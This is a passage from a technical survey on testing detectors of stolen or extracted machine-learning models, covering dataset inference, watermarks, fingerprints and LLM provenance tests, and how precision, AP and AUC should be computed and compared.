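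In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same fault in models that start from pretrained weights. They too split CIFAR-10 into two halves, and fine-tuned a VGG16 and a ResNet18, both pretrained on ImageNet. Dataset inference flagged the ResNet18 from one half as stolen from the VGG16 trained on the other, despite their different architectures, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁸. In the opposite direction the p-value was 10⁻²⁸. A third model, a VGG16 trained on very noisy images and only 64% accurate, still had a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

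The main comparison also included extracted models. The protected models were versions of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on 200 ImageNet categories. The p-values came from 100 images, and any p-value below 0.01 counted as an accusation.

| Suspect | Dataset inference, CIFAR-10 | Holmes, CIFAR-10 | Dataset inference, ImageNet | Holmes, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
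| Extracted from labels | 0.28 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³² |
| Extracted from raw output scores | 0.26 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Independent | 10⁻⁹ | 0.20 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, dataset inference ranked the innocent model above both extracted ones, so no threshold could have separated them correctly. Szyller and colleagues had found a similar reversal. When a thief trained on the owner's images but used adversarial training, the stolen model had a p-value of 0.15 and escaped detection, though this lowered the model's accuracy by about six percentage points.

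Holmes, the rival method that Zhu and colleagues propose, uses an innocent lookalike of the protected model for comparison. The owner makes the lookalike by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on half of the owner's images, leaving out those that the protected model learned best. The owner also makes a third model by deliberately spoiling what the protected model learned from its best-learned images. After subtracting the third model's outputs, a classifier learns to tell the protected model's outputs from the lookalike's. Without the lookalike, the p-value for the independent CIFAR-10 model fell from 0.20 to 10⁻¹⁰, so Holmes wrongly flagged that model as stolen.

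However, Holmes was given an easier test than dataset inference. Its independent model for CIFAR-10 was trained on TinyImages, a separate collection of small photographs, and the one for ImageNet was trained on 200 other categories, a different task. Zhu and colleagues report no result for Holmes on the disjoint halves of CIFAR-10 that they used against dataset inference. Holmes is clearly better on the easier models, where dataset inference also failed, but these tests don't show whether it would avoid falsely accusing a competitor with very similar data.

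Szyller and colleagues thank the inventors of dataset inference for their feedback, but the inventors do not appear to have published a rebuttal. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which adapts the method to language models, is the closest to one. It requires that the suspected training texts and the comparison texts come from the same distribution and do not overlap, and it tests for false positives by comparing two halves of a set the model never trained on.

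The requirement is hard to meet in practice. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tried the method on blog posts, where each blog has its own subjects and vocabulary. Even a small difference between the comparison texts and the suspected ones caused many false positives, on texts that the model had never trained on. The paper proposes generating synthetic comparison texts that match the suspected ones. (A dishonest owner could also choose mismatched texts on purpose.)

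*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) raises a deeper objection. Estimating how often such a method would accuse an innocent developer requires knowing what innocent versions of the suspect model would look like. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company knows the training data or how the company sampled it, so the independent models a laboratory makes as negatives are only a guess at the right comparison.

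The same paper suggests planting something random. If an owner picks a watermark key at random from 1,000 equally likely keys, and the suspect model never learned from the watermarked answers, the real key has a one in a thousand chance of getting the highest score, however the suspect was made. The 999 unused keys take the place of negatives. A fingerprint has no randomly chosen key, so it can't be tested this way.

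### Public models as negatives

Downloading independent models takes far less compute than training dozens of them. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 910 public image classifiers, covering 42 data sets and 220 architectures. Of these, 665 are benchmark models, most of them trained for the highest possible accuracy, and 245 come from research on security and privacy.

Their reasons for using public models also apply to testing detectors of stolen models, though they did not test any. Security researchers usually train a few popular architectures on a few small data sets and spend little time on tuning. In well-known papers on model stealing and on detecting training data, the CIFAR-100 models averaged 69.0% accuracy, while comparable public models averaged 78.5%. Weak models are poor negatives because a detector may separate them from good copies by quality alone.

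Public models can also reveal false alarms that a small home-made group would miss. Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an answer the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the benchmark models, which they assumed were all clean. It flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN. After examining the supposed triggers, they concluded that the alarms were false.

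When a stolen-model detector flags a public model, there is no trigger to inspect, so the alarm may be false or somebody may have trained that model on the protected model's answers. Zhang and colleagues say they can guarantee the quality of models from official libraries, but not of those from sources such as Kaggle, a data-science competition site. The libraries also give more confidence that a model used no extra data, but they mostly hold well-known architectures trained on standard data sets.

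A model that was public before the protected model existed cannot be a copy of it. SecurityNet records the year each benchmark model's type first appeared, not the year its trained weights were published, so an experimenter would have to look up the publication date. An older model may still be related to the protected one if the owner built the protected model from its weights. If many of the downloaded models descend from one set of pretrained weights, testing a hundred of them may be more like testing a handful of separate negatives.

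Experimenters can reduce the uncertainty by training the hardest negatives themselves, so that they know exactly what went into them. They can then add public models for variety. If they report the two groups separately, the false-alarm rate for the models with a known history remains valid even when the detector flags a public model of doubtful origin.

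## Scoring each suspect model

A detector sends probes to each suspect and turns the answers into a single score. Depending on the detector, the score measures how closely the answers resemble the protected model's, how strongly they carry a watermark, or how much they look like the answers of known copies.

### Comparing answers

The simplest score is agreement, the share of probes on which the suspect *g* gives the same answer as the protected model *f*. For T probes,

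μ = (number of probes x with f(x) = g(x)) / T

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses agreement to test whether one language model is a modified version of another. The test sends both models the same random prompts and compares only the first *token* (a word or part of a word) of each reply. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", because nearly every model continues with "be".

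Unrelated models sometimes agree, so Nikolić and colleagues also measure how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which do the same kind of work as the protected model but are not the suspect's ancestors. They accuse the suspect only if it agrees with the protected model significantly more often than with every control. Suppose the suspect matches the protected model on 300 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 220. A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. If the suspect matched the closest control on 290, the gap could easily be due to chance.

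The controls have to be similar enough to the protected model. If the protected model writes computer code and the controls are general language models, any rival code model will look like a copy. On two collections totaling over 600 public models, 90–95% of the accusations were correct, and the method found 80–90% of the derived models. But most of the derived models were fine-tuned from their parents' weights, so the figures may not hold for extracted models.

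A score can also use more than the top answer. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each of 250 prompts. It divides the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one, so two lists that share ten tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. Some tokens are common whatever the prompt, so it subtracts the overlap between lists for different prompts. After this correction, models trained independently on identical data averaged 0.35, fine-tuned models and their bases averaged 0.33, and pairs with no known relationship averaged 0.17. The first two averages cover only three pairs each, but they show that models trained on the same data can be as similar as a fine-tuned model and its base.

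Long replies rarely match word for word, so *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures the probability the protected model assigns to the suspect's reply, then subtracts the average for other models' replies to the same query. If the difference is positive over many queries, the suspect writes more like the protected model than the others do. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) averages a similarity score over many inputs for each of several possible teachers and picks the teacher with the highest average. This method picks a teacher even if the suspect had none, so it is useful only when there is already reason to think the suspect had one.

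### DeepJudge's distances and votes

DeepJudge, Chen and colleagues' detector, uses two distances when the owner can see only a suspect's outputs. The first, the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD), compares all the probabilities in an answer:

JSD = (1 / 2T) Σₓ [ K(f(x), q(x)) + K(g(x), q(x)) ], where q(x) = (f(x) + g(x)) / 2

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also served as the loss for soft labels. If the protected model gives a review a 60% chance of being positive and the suspect gives it 90%, the midpoint *q* is 75%. The protected model's divergence from *q* is 0.054 and the suspect's is 0.072, so the JSD is 0.063. A suspect that gave 62% would score 0.0002. Identical answers score 0, and the maximum is 0.69.

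The second, the robustness distance (RobD), depends on specially made test inputs. Chen and colleagues take images that the protected model classifies with high confidence and alter each one slightly to make the model misclassify it. A copy has learned similar decision boundaries, so many of the same alterations should fool it too. An independent model should still get most of the images right. RobD is the difference between the two models' accuracies on the altered images:

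RobD = | accuracy of g − accuracy of f |

If the protected model gets 2% of them right, a copy 30% and an independent model 95%, the copy scores 0.28 and the independent model 0.93.

RobD depends heavily on how the images are altered. With the default method, PGD, fine-tuned copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average RobD of 0.19, and independent models had about 0.92. With CW, which makes the smallest changes it can, the figures were 0.91 and nearly 1.00. Changes that small seldom fool any model except the one they were made for.

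For each distance, Chen and colleagues calculate a 99% lower confidence bound from the independent models' scores and multiply it by 0.9 to get the threshold. A distance at or below its threshold counts as a vote for copying, and DeepJudge flags the suspect if more than half of the votes are for copying. When there are only two distances, both must be at or below their thresholds. The table shows the average distances on CIFAR-10.

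| Suspect | RobD | JSD | Votes for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted with ESA | 0.144 | 0.249 | 2 of 2 |
| Extracted with Knockoff | 0.715 | 0.436 | 2 of 2 |
| Extracted with JBA | 0.497 | 0.541 | 1 of 2 |
| Independent, same data | 0.920 | 0.603 | 0 of 2 |
| Independent, other data | 0.926 | 0.615 | 0 of 2 |
| Threshold | 0.816 | 0.537 | |

DeepJudge failed to flag the JBA copies, which were weak and missed the second vote by only 0.004. DeepJudge has four more distances, but they require access to the suspect model's internal layers.

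Dividing the JSD threshold by 0.9 gives a lower bound of 0.597, just under the independent models' averages. The bound seems to apply to their average rather than to individual models, some of which must fall below it, so nearly all the safety margin comes from the factor of 0.9. Chen and colleagues write that lowering this factor raises the false positive rate, but under their formula it should reduce the rate, because a lower factor lowers the threshold and fewer models are flagged.

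DeepJudge correctly cleared the independent models, but its thresholds had been set using those same models. The gap is wide enough that this probably changed no verdict. Still, clearing them is weaker evidence than clearing independent models that played no part in setting the thresholds.

### Measuring a watermark

For watermarks made of words, a common score is the *hit ratio*. The owner picks some words that have synonyms and always uses one member of each pair, say "large" instead of "big". Then

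hit ratio = (watermarked words in the suspect's text) / (all words from those pairs in the text)

If a suspect's translations contain 200 words from the pairs and 180 of them are the owner's choices, the hit ratio is 0.9. An independent model will not score 0, because it also writes "large" sometimes. If its training texts favoured the owner's choices, it could score high.

The score for a watermark made of a wave is a signal-to-noise ratio called P_snr. Zhao and colleagues hid one such wave, taken from an earlier watermark for image classifiers, in a text classifier's probabilities. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) extends this watermark to models that write text, in a version called GINSEW. Calculating P_snr takes five steps.

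1. Turn each probe into a number between 0 and 1 with the secret key. This number, the *hash*, depends on a single token, such as the second one in the text.
2. Send the probe to the suspect and record the probability of the label that carries the watermark. GINSEW has no labels, so the key splits the vocabulary at random into two halves, and the owner records the total probability of the first half each time the suspect chooses a token.
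3. Discard the pairs with low probabilities. In one GINSEW example the cut-off was 0.6.
4. Compute the power spectrum, which shows how well a wave of each frequency fits the remaining pairs. The method used, the Lomb–Scargle periodogram, works even when the hashes are unevenly spaced.
5. Divide the average power in a narrow window around the secret frequency by the average power at all other frequencies:

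P_snr = P_signal / P_noise

In these experiments the secret frequency was 16, which gives about two and a half waves as the hash goes from 0 to 1. For four texts with hashes of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a model that would give each a probability of 60% without the watermark returns about 71%, 43%, 71% and 43% with it. A good copy's probabilities rise and fall in the same pattern, while an independent model's are unrelated to the hash. If the average power is 30 near the secret frequency and 1.5 elsewhere, P_snr is 20.

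In the classifier experiments, across four tasks with both soft and hard labels, every extracted model scored at least 16.19 and every negative at most 4.775, so the ranking was perfect. The negatives' scores ranged from almost 0 to almost 5, about what noise alone would produce. With a narrow window, roughly one negative in 150 would score above 5 by chance.

The probes need many different hashes. When Zhao and colleagues put the watermark on determiners in a task that labels parts of speech, the signal was weak because there are only a few determiners, such as "the" and "a", and each has one hash, which gives too few points to show a wave. The number of probes matters too. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (2022), which introduced the wave watermark for images, reports reliable detection with 100 pairs for a single watermarked model and 1,000 for an ensemble of eight.

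The owner can use a customer's stored queries as probes. This should make detection easier, because the copy was trained on watermarked answers to those queries, but the owner must know which account the copier used. In one example, the classifier watermark still showed a clear peak when the probes came from the half of the data that the copier had not sent.

### Training a verifier on example models

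The owner can train a classifier, called a verifier, on the answers of models whose origin is known, instead of choosing a formula. *Seeds Don't Lie* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) does this with the mistakes a classifier makes because of its random seed. Its method is named Robust Adaptive Watermarking (RAW), but it is a fingerprint because it leaves the protected model unchanged.

They first trained twenty small classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 data, with the same design but different seeds, and extracted a copy of each. On 10% of the test images, exactly one of the twenty was wrong. About one in six of these mistakes reappeared in the copy of the model that made it.

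RAW takes images that the protected model gets wrong and alters them to make the model more confident in its wrong answer. It then measures how confident extracted and independent models are in the same wrong answer, and keeps the images where the two groups differ most. For each of these images, it trains a simple classifier that labels a suspect "extracted" or "not extracted" based on the suspect's confidence in that answer. The suspect's score is the share of classifiers that label it "extracted".

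Choosing probes by how well they separate the test models can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate images, and on each one every model, copied or not, has a 50% chance of matching the protected model's mistake. An experimenter compares ten copies with ten independent models and keeps the twenty images that separate them best. Purely by luck, the copies will match on about 84% of those images and the independent models on about 16%. Testing the detector on the same twenty models would then give a nearly perfect result, even though new models of both kinds would match half of the time. This error is called *leakage* because information about the test models gets into the detector before the test.

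Shams and colleagues avoided it by using separate models. They built each detector with 30 extracted and 30 independent models, then tested it on 15 new models of each kind. The new extracted models came from an attack not used to build the detector. They repeated the procedure 20 times, each time with a new protected model. The table gives the results for naive Bayes, the better of two kinds of classifier. The last column is the share of extracted models that the detector could catch without flagging any independent models.

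| Attacks used to build | Attack tested | AUC | Caught with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning, distillation | Retraining | 99.9% | 91% |
| Transfer learning | Retraining | 99.7% | 87% |
| Distillation | Retraining | 89.0% | 21% |
| Transfer learning, retraining | Distillation | 96.4% | 52% |
| Retraining | Distillation | 96.7% | 61% |
| Transfer learning | Distillation | 92.4% | 6% |

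The detector often recognised copies made by an attack that was not among the examples used to build it, but its performance depended heavily on those examples. One version had an AUC of 92.4% but caught only 6% of the copies when its threshold was set to give no false positives. Adding a second attack to the examples usually helped, but not when the test attack was distillation and the examples already included retraining.

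The results varied even more when the thief altered the copies. For copies made by retraining and then pruned, a detector built with transfer-learned and distilled copies had an AUC of 99.2%, while one built with distilled and quantized copies had 44%, which is worse than chance. Shams and colleagues point out that for every altered attack they tried, some set of examples gave an AUC above 81%, but they found the best set by looking at the test results. An owner who doesn't know what the thief did can't do this, so the average over all the sets would be a fairer estimate.

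The independent models in the test had the same architectures as those used to build the detector. In the main test, all the copies shared the protected model's architecture but some of the independent models did not, so the detector's scores may partly reflect architecture rather than copying. On copies with a different architecture, DenseNet, the AUC was 99.9% for a detector built with transfer learning and 75.8% for one built with distillation, which suggests that architecture does not fully explain the results.

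### LiteGuard and unseen models

Training dozens of example models takes a lot of computation, but a verifier trained on only a few may memorise their peculiarities. *LiteGuard* tries to reduce both problems. It trains 100 probes, each with its own small verifier that weighs the numbers in a suspect's answer and returns a value between 0 and 1. The suspect's score is the average of these values. An older method, MetaV, feeds the answers to all the probes into one larger network, which memorises more easily because it has many more adjustable numbers.

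*LiteGuard* also adds *checkpoints*, snapshots of a model saved during its training, to the example models. In the main experiment, each detector had only the protected model and one independent model to learn from, with checkpoints of both for LiteGuard. The test used 100 other independent models and 91 pirated ones: the protected model and 15 variants from each of six modifications, one of which was distillation. (The paper calls the building and test sets completely disjoint, but the protected model is in both. One model in 91 can hardly matter.)

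| Task | MetaV, all pirated models | LiteGuard, all pirated models | LiteGuard, distilled models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 67.6% | 93.6% | 78.6% |
| Predicting protein properties | 82.4% | 90.2% | 53.4% |
| Generating housing data | 78.3% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Predicting molecular properties | 59.8% | 80.3% | 64.5% |
| Generating weather data | 85.4% | 97.1% | 99.1% |

LiteGuard's AUC was higher than MetaV's on every task. The comparison puts MetaV at a disadvantage because it was designed for large sets of examples. On the molecular task, MetaV with 30 trained models per group did about as well as LiteGuard with five.

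For model extraction, the last column matters most. On the protein task, LiteGuard had an overall AUC of 90.2% but was barely better than chance on distilled models. The only pirated examples it had learned from were the protected model and that model's checkpoints. It did well on models with modified weights, which made up most of the test, but on three of the five tasks, much of what it had learned did not carry over to models trained on the protected model's answers.

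### Keeping scores comparable

Every suspect in a test should get the same probes. If the copies get one set of images and the independent models another, a difference in scores may come from the images.

Experimenters should also state in advance whether a high or a low score is suspicious. High agreement, hit ratio and P_snr point to copying, but so do low JSD, RobD and p-values. Reversing the direction turns an AUC of 95% into 5%, which is easy to notice, but an experimenter who gets 44% could reverse the direction afterward and report 56% with less chance of anyone noticing.

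Probes and settings should be final before the test models are scored. Wu and colleagues fixed their 250 prompts before computing any similarity. For P_snr, the settings include the width of the frequency window and the cut-off for low probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note that users of GINSEW can adjust such parameters to improve its performance, which is reasonable if they do so on models outside the test set.

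Probes that are changed after a failure need to be confirmed on new models. When Chen and colleagues tested stolen models that a thief had hardened with adversarial training, DeepJudge's two output distances failed to detect them. RobD worked again after they replaced the images that the protected model classified with the most confidence with those it classified with the least. This result is useful, but it comes from the same models that prompted the change. Probes also have to stay secret. Training a stolen model on DeepJudge's own test inputs raised its RobD to 0.985, above the average for independent models, although fresh inputs exposed the model again.

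A comparison of detectors should give each one the same access to the suspect model and the same number of queries. GINSEW can work from text alone by recording only whether each word belongs to the first half of the vocabulary, but its detection score, P_snr, was then 8.35 for one copy, compared with more than 20 in an example that used probabilities. When the score is a p-value, extra queries alone can make the evidence look stronger.

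Many language models choose their words partly at random, which lowers agreement even between identical models. Suppose a model begins its reply with one of three words, whose probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. Two exact copies, asked once each, will choose the same word only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Nikolić and colleagues point out that a tester can ask repeatedly and take the most frequent answer. With 100 repetitions per model, the two copies would agree about 97% of the time, but each prompt then requires 100 queries per model. Every suspect should get the same number of repetitions, because a model that answers fewer times will seem less like the protected model than it is.

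## Average precision and the other ranking measures

Two detectors' raw scores are hard to compare. In Zhao and colleagues' classifier experiments, the watermark score P_snr ranged from almost 0 to about 29, while the JSD, for which low values are suspicious, ranged from 0.001 to 0.444. A threshold for each detector would convert its scores into verdicts, but a good detector with a badly chosen threshold could appear worse than a weaker one. Zhao and colleagues therefore ranked the suspects by each score and compared the rankings, which requires neither a common scale nor a threshold.

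### Precision, recall, AP and AUC

Suppose a detector ranks N suspects, R of them extracted and the other N − R independent, and the owner accuses the top k. Then

precision(k) = (extracted models in the top k) / k

recall(k) = (extracted models in the top k) / R

false positive rate(k) = (independent models in the top k) / (N − R)

Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The table goes through an invented ranking of three extracted models (E) and five independent ones (I), from most to least suspicious.

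| Rank k | Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | I | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 3 | E | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 4 | I | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 5 | I | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 6 | E | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 7 | I | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| 8 | I | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision at the ranks where an extracted model stands:

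AP = (1/R) Σ precision(k), summed over the ranks k of the extracted models

Here the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. If we pick one of the extracted models at random and accuse it along with every suspect ranked above it, on average 72% of the accused will be extracted models.

The AUC compares every extracted model with every independent one:

AUC = (pairs in which the extracted model ranks higher + half of the tied pairs) / (R × (N − R))

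The first extracted model outranks all five independent ones, the second outranks four and the third outranks two, so the AUC is 11/15, or 0.73.

The AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. AP is one way to measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall.

### AP depends on the mix of models

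If each independent model is replaced by ten at the same place in the ranking, the extracted models rank 1st, 12th and 33rd out of 53. AP falls to (1/1 + 2/12 + 3/33) / 3 = 0.42, but the AUC is still 110/150 = 0.73.

The detector has not become any worse at telling copies from independent models. What changed is the number of independent models available to crowd in above the second and third copies. Precision depends on that number directly:

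precision = TPR × R / (TPR × R + FPR × (N − R))

At the threshold that catches two of the three copies, the true positive rate is 2/3 and the false positive rate is 1/5 in both versions. The detector makes two correct accusations in each version, but it makes one false accusation with five independent models and ten with fifty.

Average precision (AP) depends on the share of copies among the tested models. Experimenters choose that share, often based on how many models they can afford to train. They can't match it to real cases, as a medical study could match the share of patients who have a disease, because nobody knows what share of real suspects are copies. Two detectors may therefore be equally good even if one has an AP of 0.9 on a test with equal numbers of copies and independent models and the other has an AP of 0.7 on a test with ten times as many independent models as copies.

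### What random scores would achieve

A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUC of 0.5 regardless of the proportion of positives in the test set, but its expected AP varies with that proportion. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) gives a short proof of the formula for expected AP.

The chance that an extracted model stands at rank k is R/N. If one does, each of the k − 1 places above it holds another extracted model with probability (R − 1)/(N − 1). The expected precision at that rank is therefore

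(1/k) × [1 + (k − 1)(R − 1)/(N − 1)]

Multiplying this by R/N, adding up over all N ranks and dividing by R gives

expected AP = (1/N) × [H_N + ((R − 1)/(N − 1)) × (N − H_N)]

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For the eight models, H_N is 2.72 and the expected AP is 0.53. The AP of 0.72 is thus less impressive than it looks. Three extracted models can occupy eight ranks in 56 ways, and nine of those give an AP of at least 0.72, so random scores would do this well about one time in six.

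*Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that R/N, which many researchers use as the chance level for AP, is only an approximation and always too low. This is because AP counts precision only at ranks where an extracted model appears, and that model counts towards its own precision. With two relevant items out of five, R/N is 0.40, but the average AP over all ten possible rankings is 0.593. The difference falls below 0.01 once there are about 600 items, far more than the number of models in most detector tests.

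The next table gives the chance level and standard deviation for the invented example and two real tests. Manzhos and colleagues also derive a formula for the standard deviation.

| Test | Extracted | All models | R/N | Expected AP of random scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Same, ten times the independent models | 3 | 53 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
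| Zhao and colleagues' classifier watermark | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| GINSEW | 20 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

In a test like the third one, an AP of 0.5 is one standard deviation above the average for random scores, so it doesn't mean that the detector half works. The lowest AP that Zhao and colleagues report for the adapted DeepJudge, 0.40, is exactly the chance level. The lowest possible AP is also above zero. If the three extracted models in the example took the last three places, the worst possible ranking, AP would still be 0.28, while the AUC would be 0.

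Medical researchers sometimes report the chance level beside the result. *CODE-II* (2025), on automated reading of heart recordings, notes that a precision-recall area of 0.60 is twelve times the chance level for a diagnosis present in 5% of the test cases, but only 1.2 times for one present in half of them. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) likewise divides AP by the share of positive cases. Both papers use R/N as the chance level, which is fine for large data sets. With only eight models, a random detector would score 1.4 times that level on average.

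### What the "mean" averages over

Mean average precision is the average of AP over Q separate rankings:

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_Q) / Q

The measure comes from research on search engines and recommendation systems, where each query or user has its own ranking. In a detector test, the separate rankings could come from different tasks, protected models or watermark keys, and a paper needs to specify which.

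Zhao and colleagues report an mAP for each language task, but they describe a single ranking of thirty models per task, so each figure appears to be a plain AP. The label matters because an average over several protected models would show whether the detector works for more than one owner, which a single ranking can't show.

Averaging has a cost too. A detector with an AP of 1.00 on three tasks and 0.40 on a fourth has an mAP of 0.85, which suggests a detector that is fairly good everywhere. If the tasks have different mixes of models, their chance levels also differ, and the chance level of the mAP is the average of them. (The mAP50 in Koda and Morikawa's bounding-box experiments is a different quantity, which averages over kinds of object and not over rankings of suspects.)

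### Ties and interpolation

Detectors that count votes give many suspects the same score. For example, DeepJudge's two output distances give each suspect zero, one or two votes. The standard rule for ties in the AUC is to count each tied pair as half, but there are several rules for AP.

If the first two models in the example tie, AP depends on which one the software lists first. It is 0.72 if the extracted model comes first. If the independent model comes first, the extracted models are at ranks 2, 3 and 6, and AP is 0.56. The AUC is 0.70 either way.

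An extreme case shows how much damage this can do. Imagine a broken detector that gives all eight suspects the same score.

| Treatment of ties | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the order of the input file, with extracted models listed first | 1.00 |
| Draw a straight line from precision 1 at zero recall to the final point | 0.69 |
| Average over all possible orders | 0.53 |
| Treat the tied models as one step | 0.38 |

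The first rule gives the detector a perfect AP, even though the detector provides no information and its AUC is 0.50. This rule is dangerous in practice because experimenters often store their positive cases first. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) examined ten programs that compute the area under the precision-recall curve and found that one, PerfMeas, breaks ties by input order.

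Chen, Miao and colleagues also ran all ten programs on a classifier that sorted blood cells into one type or "other" and so produced only two scores. The programs returned six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684, though most agreed on the AUC. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, changing the program and settings moved one team from first place to last of thirteen. Chen, Miao and colleagues recommend naming the program, its version and its method, and avoiding straight-line interpolation between groups of tied scores.

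Drawing straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve can overstate precision, because precision doesn't change linearly with recall. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives the example of a test with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One threshold flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, for a precision of 0.50, and a lower one flags 10 positives and 30 negatives, for a precision of 0.25. Between the two, each additional positive comes with five more negatives. At 7 positives there are 15 negatives, so the precision is 0.32, but a straight line would put it at 0.40. The error can be much larger when the points are far apart. In another of the paper's examples, the correct area under the curve is 0.031, but straight lines give 0.50.

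Interpolated AP usually replaces the precision at each extracted model with the highest precision found at that recall or any higher recall. For the ranking I E E I I E I I, the three precisions are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50, so plain AP is 0.56. Interpolation raises the first precision to 0.67 and the average to 0.61. Interpolated AP is never lower than plain AP, so comparing one paper's interpolated AP with another's plain AP favours the first paper.

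### What a perfect ranking leaves out

Even an AP of 1 shows only that some threshold separates the extracted models from the independent ones in the test. Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim in their GINSEW paper, that the false positive rates become 0 when mAP reaches 1.00. This is true of the thirty negatives they trained if the threshold is chosen after seeing those models' scores, but another independent model could still score above that threshold.

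AP also doesn't show how wide the gap between the groups is, because it uses only the order of the scores. The table gives the score ranges for two of the tasks in the classifier experiments, where the copies learned from bare labels. Both detectors had an AP of 1 on both tasks.

| Score | Task | Extracted models | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSD (low is suspicious) | Film reviews | 0.004–0.005 | 0.013–0.029 |
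| JSD | Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.003–0.007 | 0.008–0.154 |
| P_snr (high is suspicious) | Film reviews | 16.38–22.77 | 0.011–4.235 |
| P_snr | Whether two sentences mean the same | 16.70–21.80 | 0.012–3.678 |

On the sentence pairs, the least suspicious copy had a JSD of 0.007 and the most suspicious negative had a JSD of 0.008, so training a few more models might well have produced an overlap. The watermark scores of the copies and negatives were far apart.

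The ranking doesn't show where to set the threshold, either. An owner who looked only at the film reviews might set the JSD threshold halfway between the groups, at 0.009. On the sentence pairs, that threshold would flag at least one negative, even though AP is perfect on both tasks. A P_snr threshold of 10 would have separated the groups on both.

### The case for AP and the case for AUC

On a single set of models, the detector with the higher AP often has the higher AUC too. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, its precision-recall curve is also nowhere below the other's, and vice versa. AP and AUC can therefore rank two detectors differently only when their curves cross.

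A second detector ranks the eight models E E I I I I I E. Its AP is 0.79, better than the first detector's 0.72, but its AUC is 0.67, worse than 0.73. It finds two copies without a false accusation but ranks the third last. The gap between the measures can be far larger. In a test with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich compare two curves. One has an AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, and the other has an AUC of 0.875 and a precision-recall area of 0.038.

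The argument for precision-recall curves is that a ROC curve can look too good when negatives greatly outnumber positives. With many thousands of negatives, hundreds of extra false positives barely change the false positive rate, but they sharply lower precision.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made this case with simulations and real data. One simulated classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives at a false positive rate of 16%. About 75% of its positive predictions were right with 1,000 negatives, but only about 25% with 10,000, although the ROC curve was the same. They also simulated two classifiers with the same area under the ROC curve, 0.8, but different areas under the precision-recall curve, because one put many more positives near the top of its ranking.

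On real data, they compared programs that search a worm's genome for genes of a certain kind, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the highest AUC, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. At most of the thresholds, nearly everything it flagged was a false positive, which would be hard to guess from the AUC alone.

Defenders of the AUC reply that it was never meant to predict precision. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers of three skill levels on data with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. Each classifier's AUC stayed the same across the three mixes, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. Richardson and colleagues see the AUC as describing the classifier, and the precision-recall area as describing the classifier together with one data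 set.

An obvious compromise is to correct the precision-recall area for the chance level. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting it, dividing by it, and rescaling so that chance becomes 0 and perfection stays 1. None of these removed the effect of the mix. The invented example shows the same thing, with the exact chance levels of 0.53 and 0.12:

| Correction | 5 independent models | 50 independent models |
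|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| AP minus chance | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| AP divided by chance | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| (AP − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but with fifty independent models, two of the corrections make it look better and the third makes it look worse. Comparing an AP with its chance level shows whether it is better than luck, but does not make APs from different mixes comparable.

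McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is the wrong ground for choosing between the measures in the first place. They rewrite both in terms of the false positive rate at each positive's score. In the notation used here,

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

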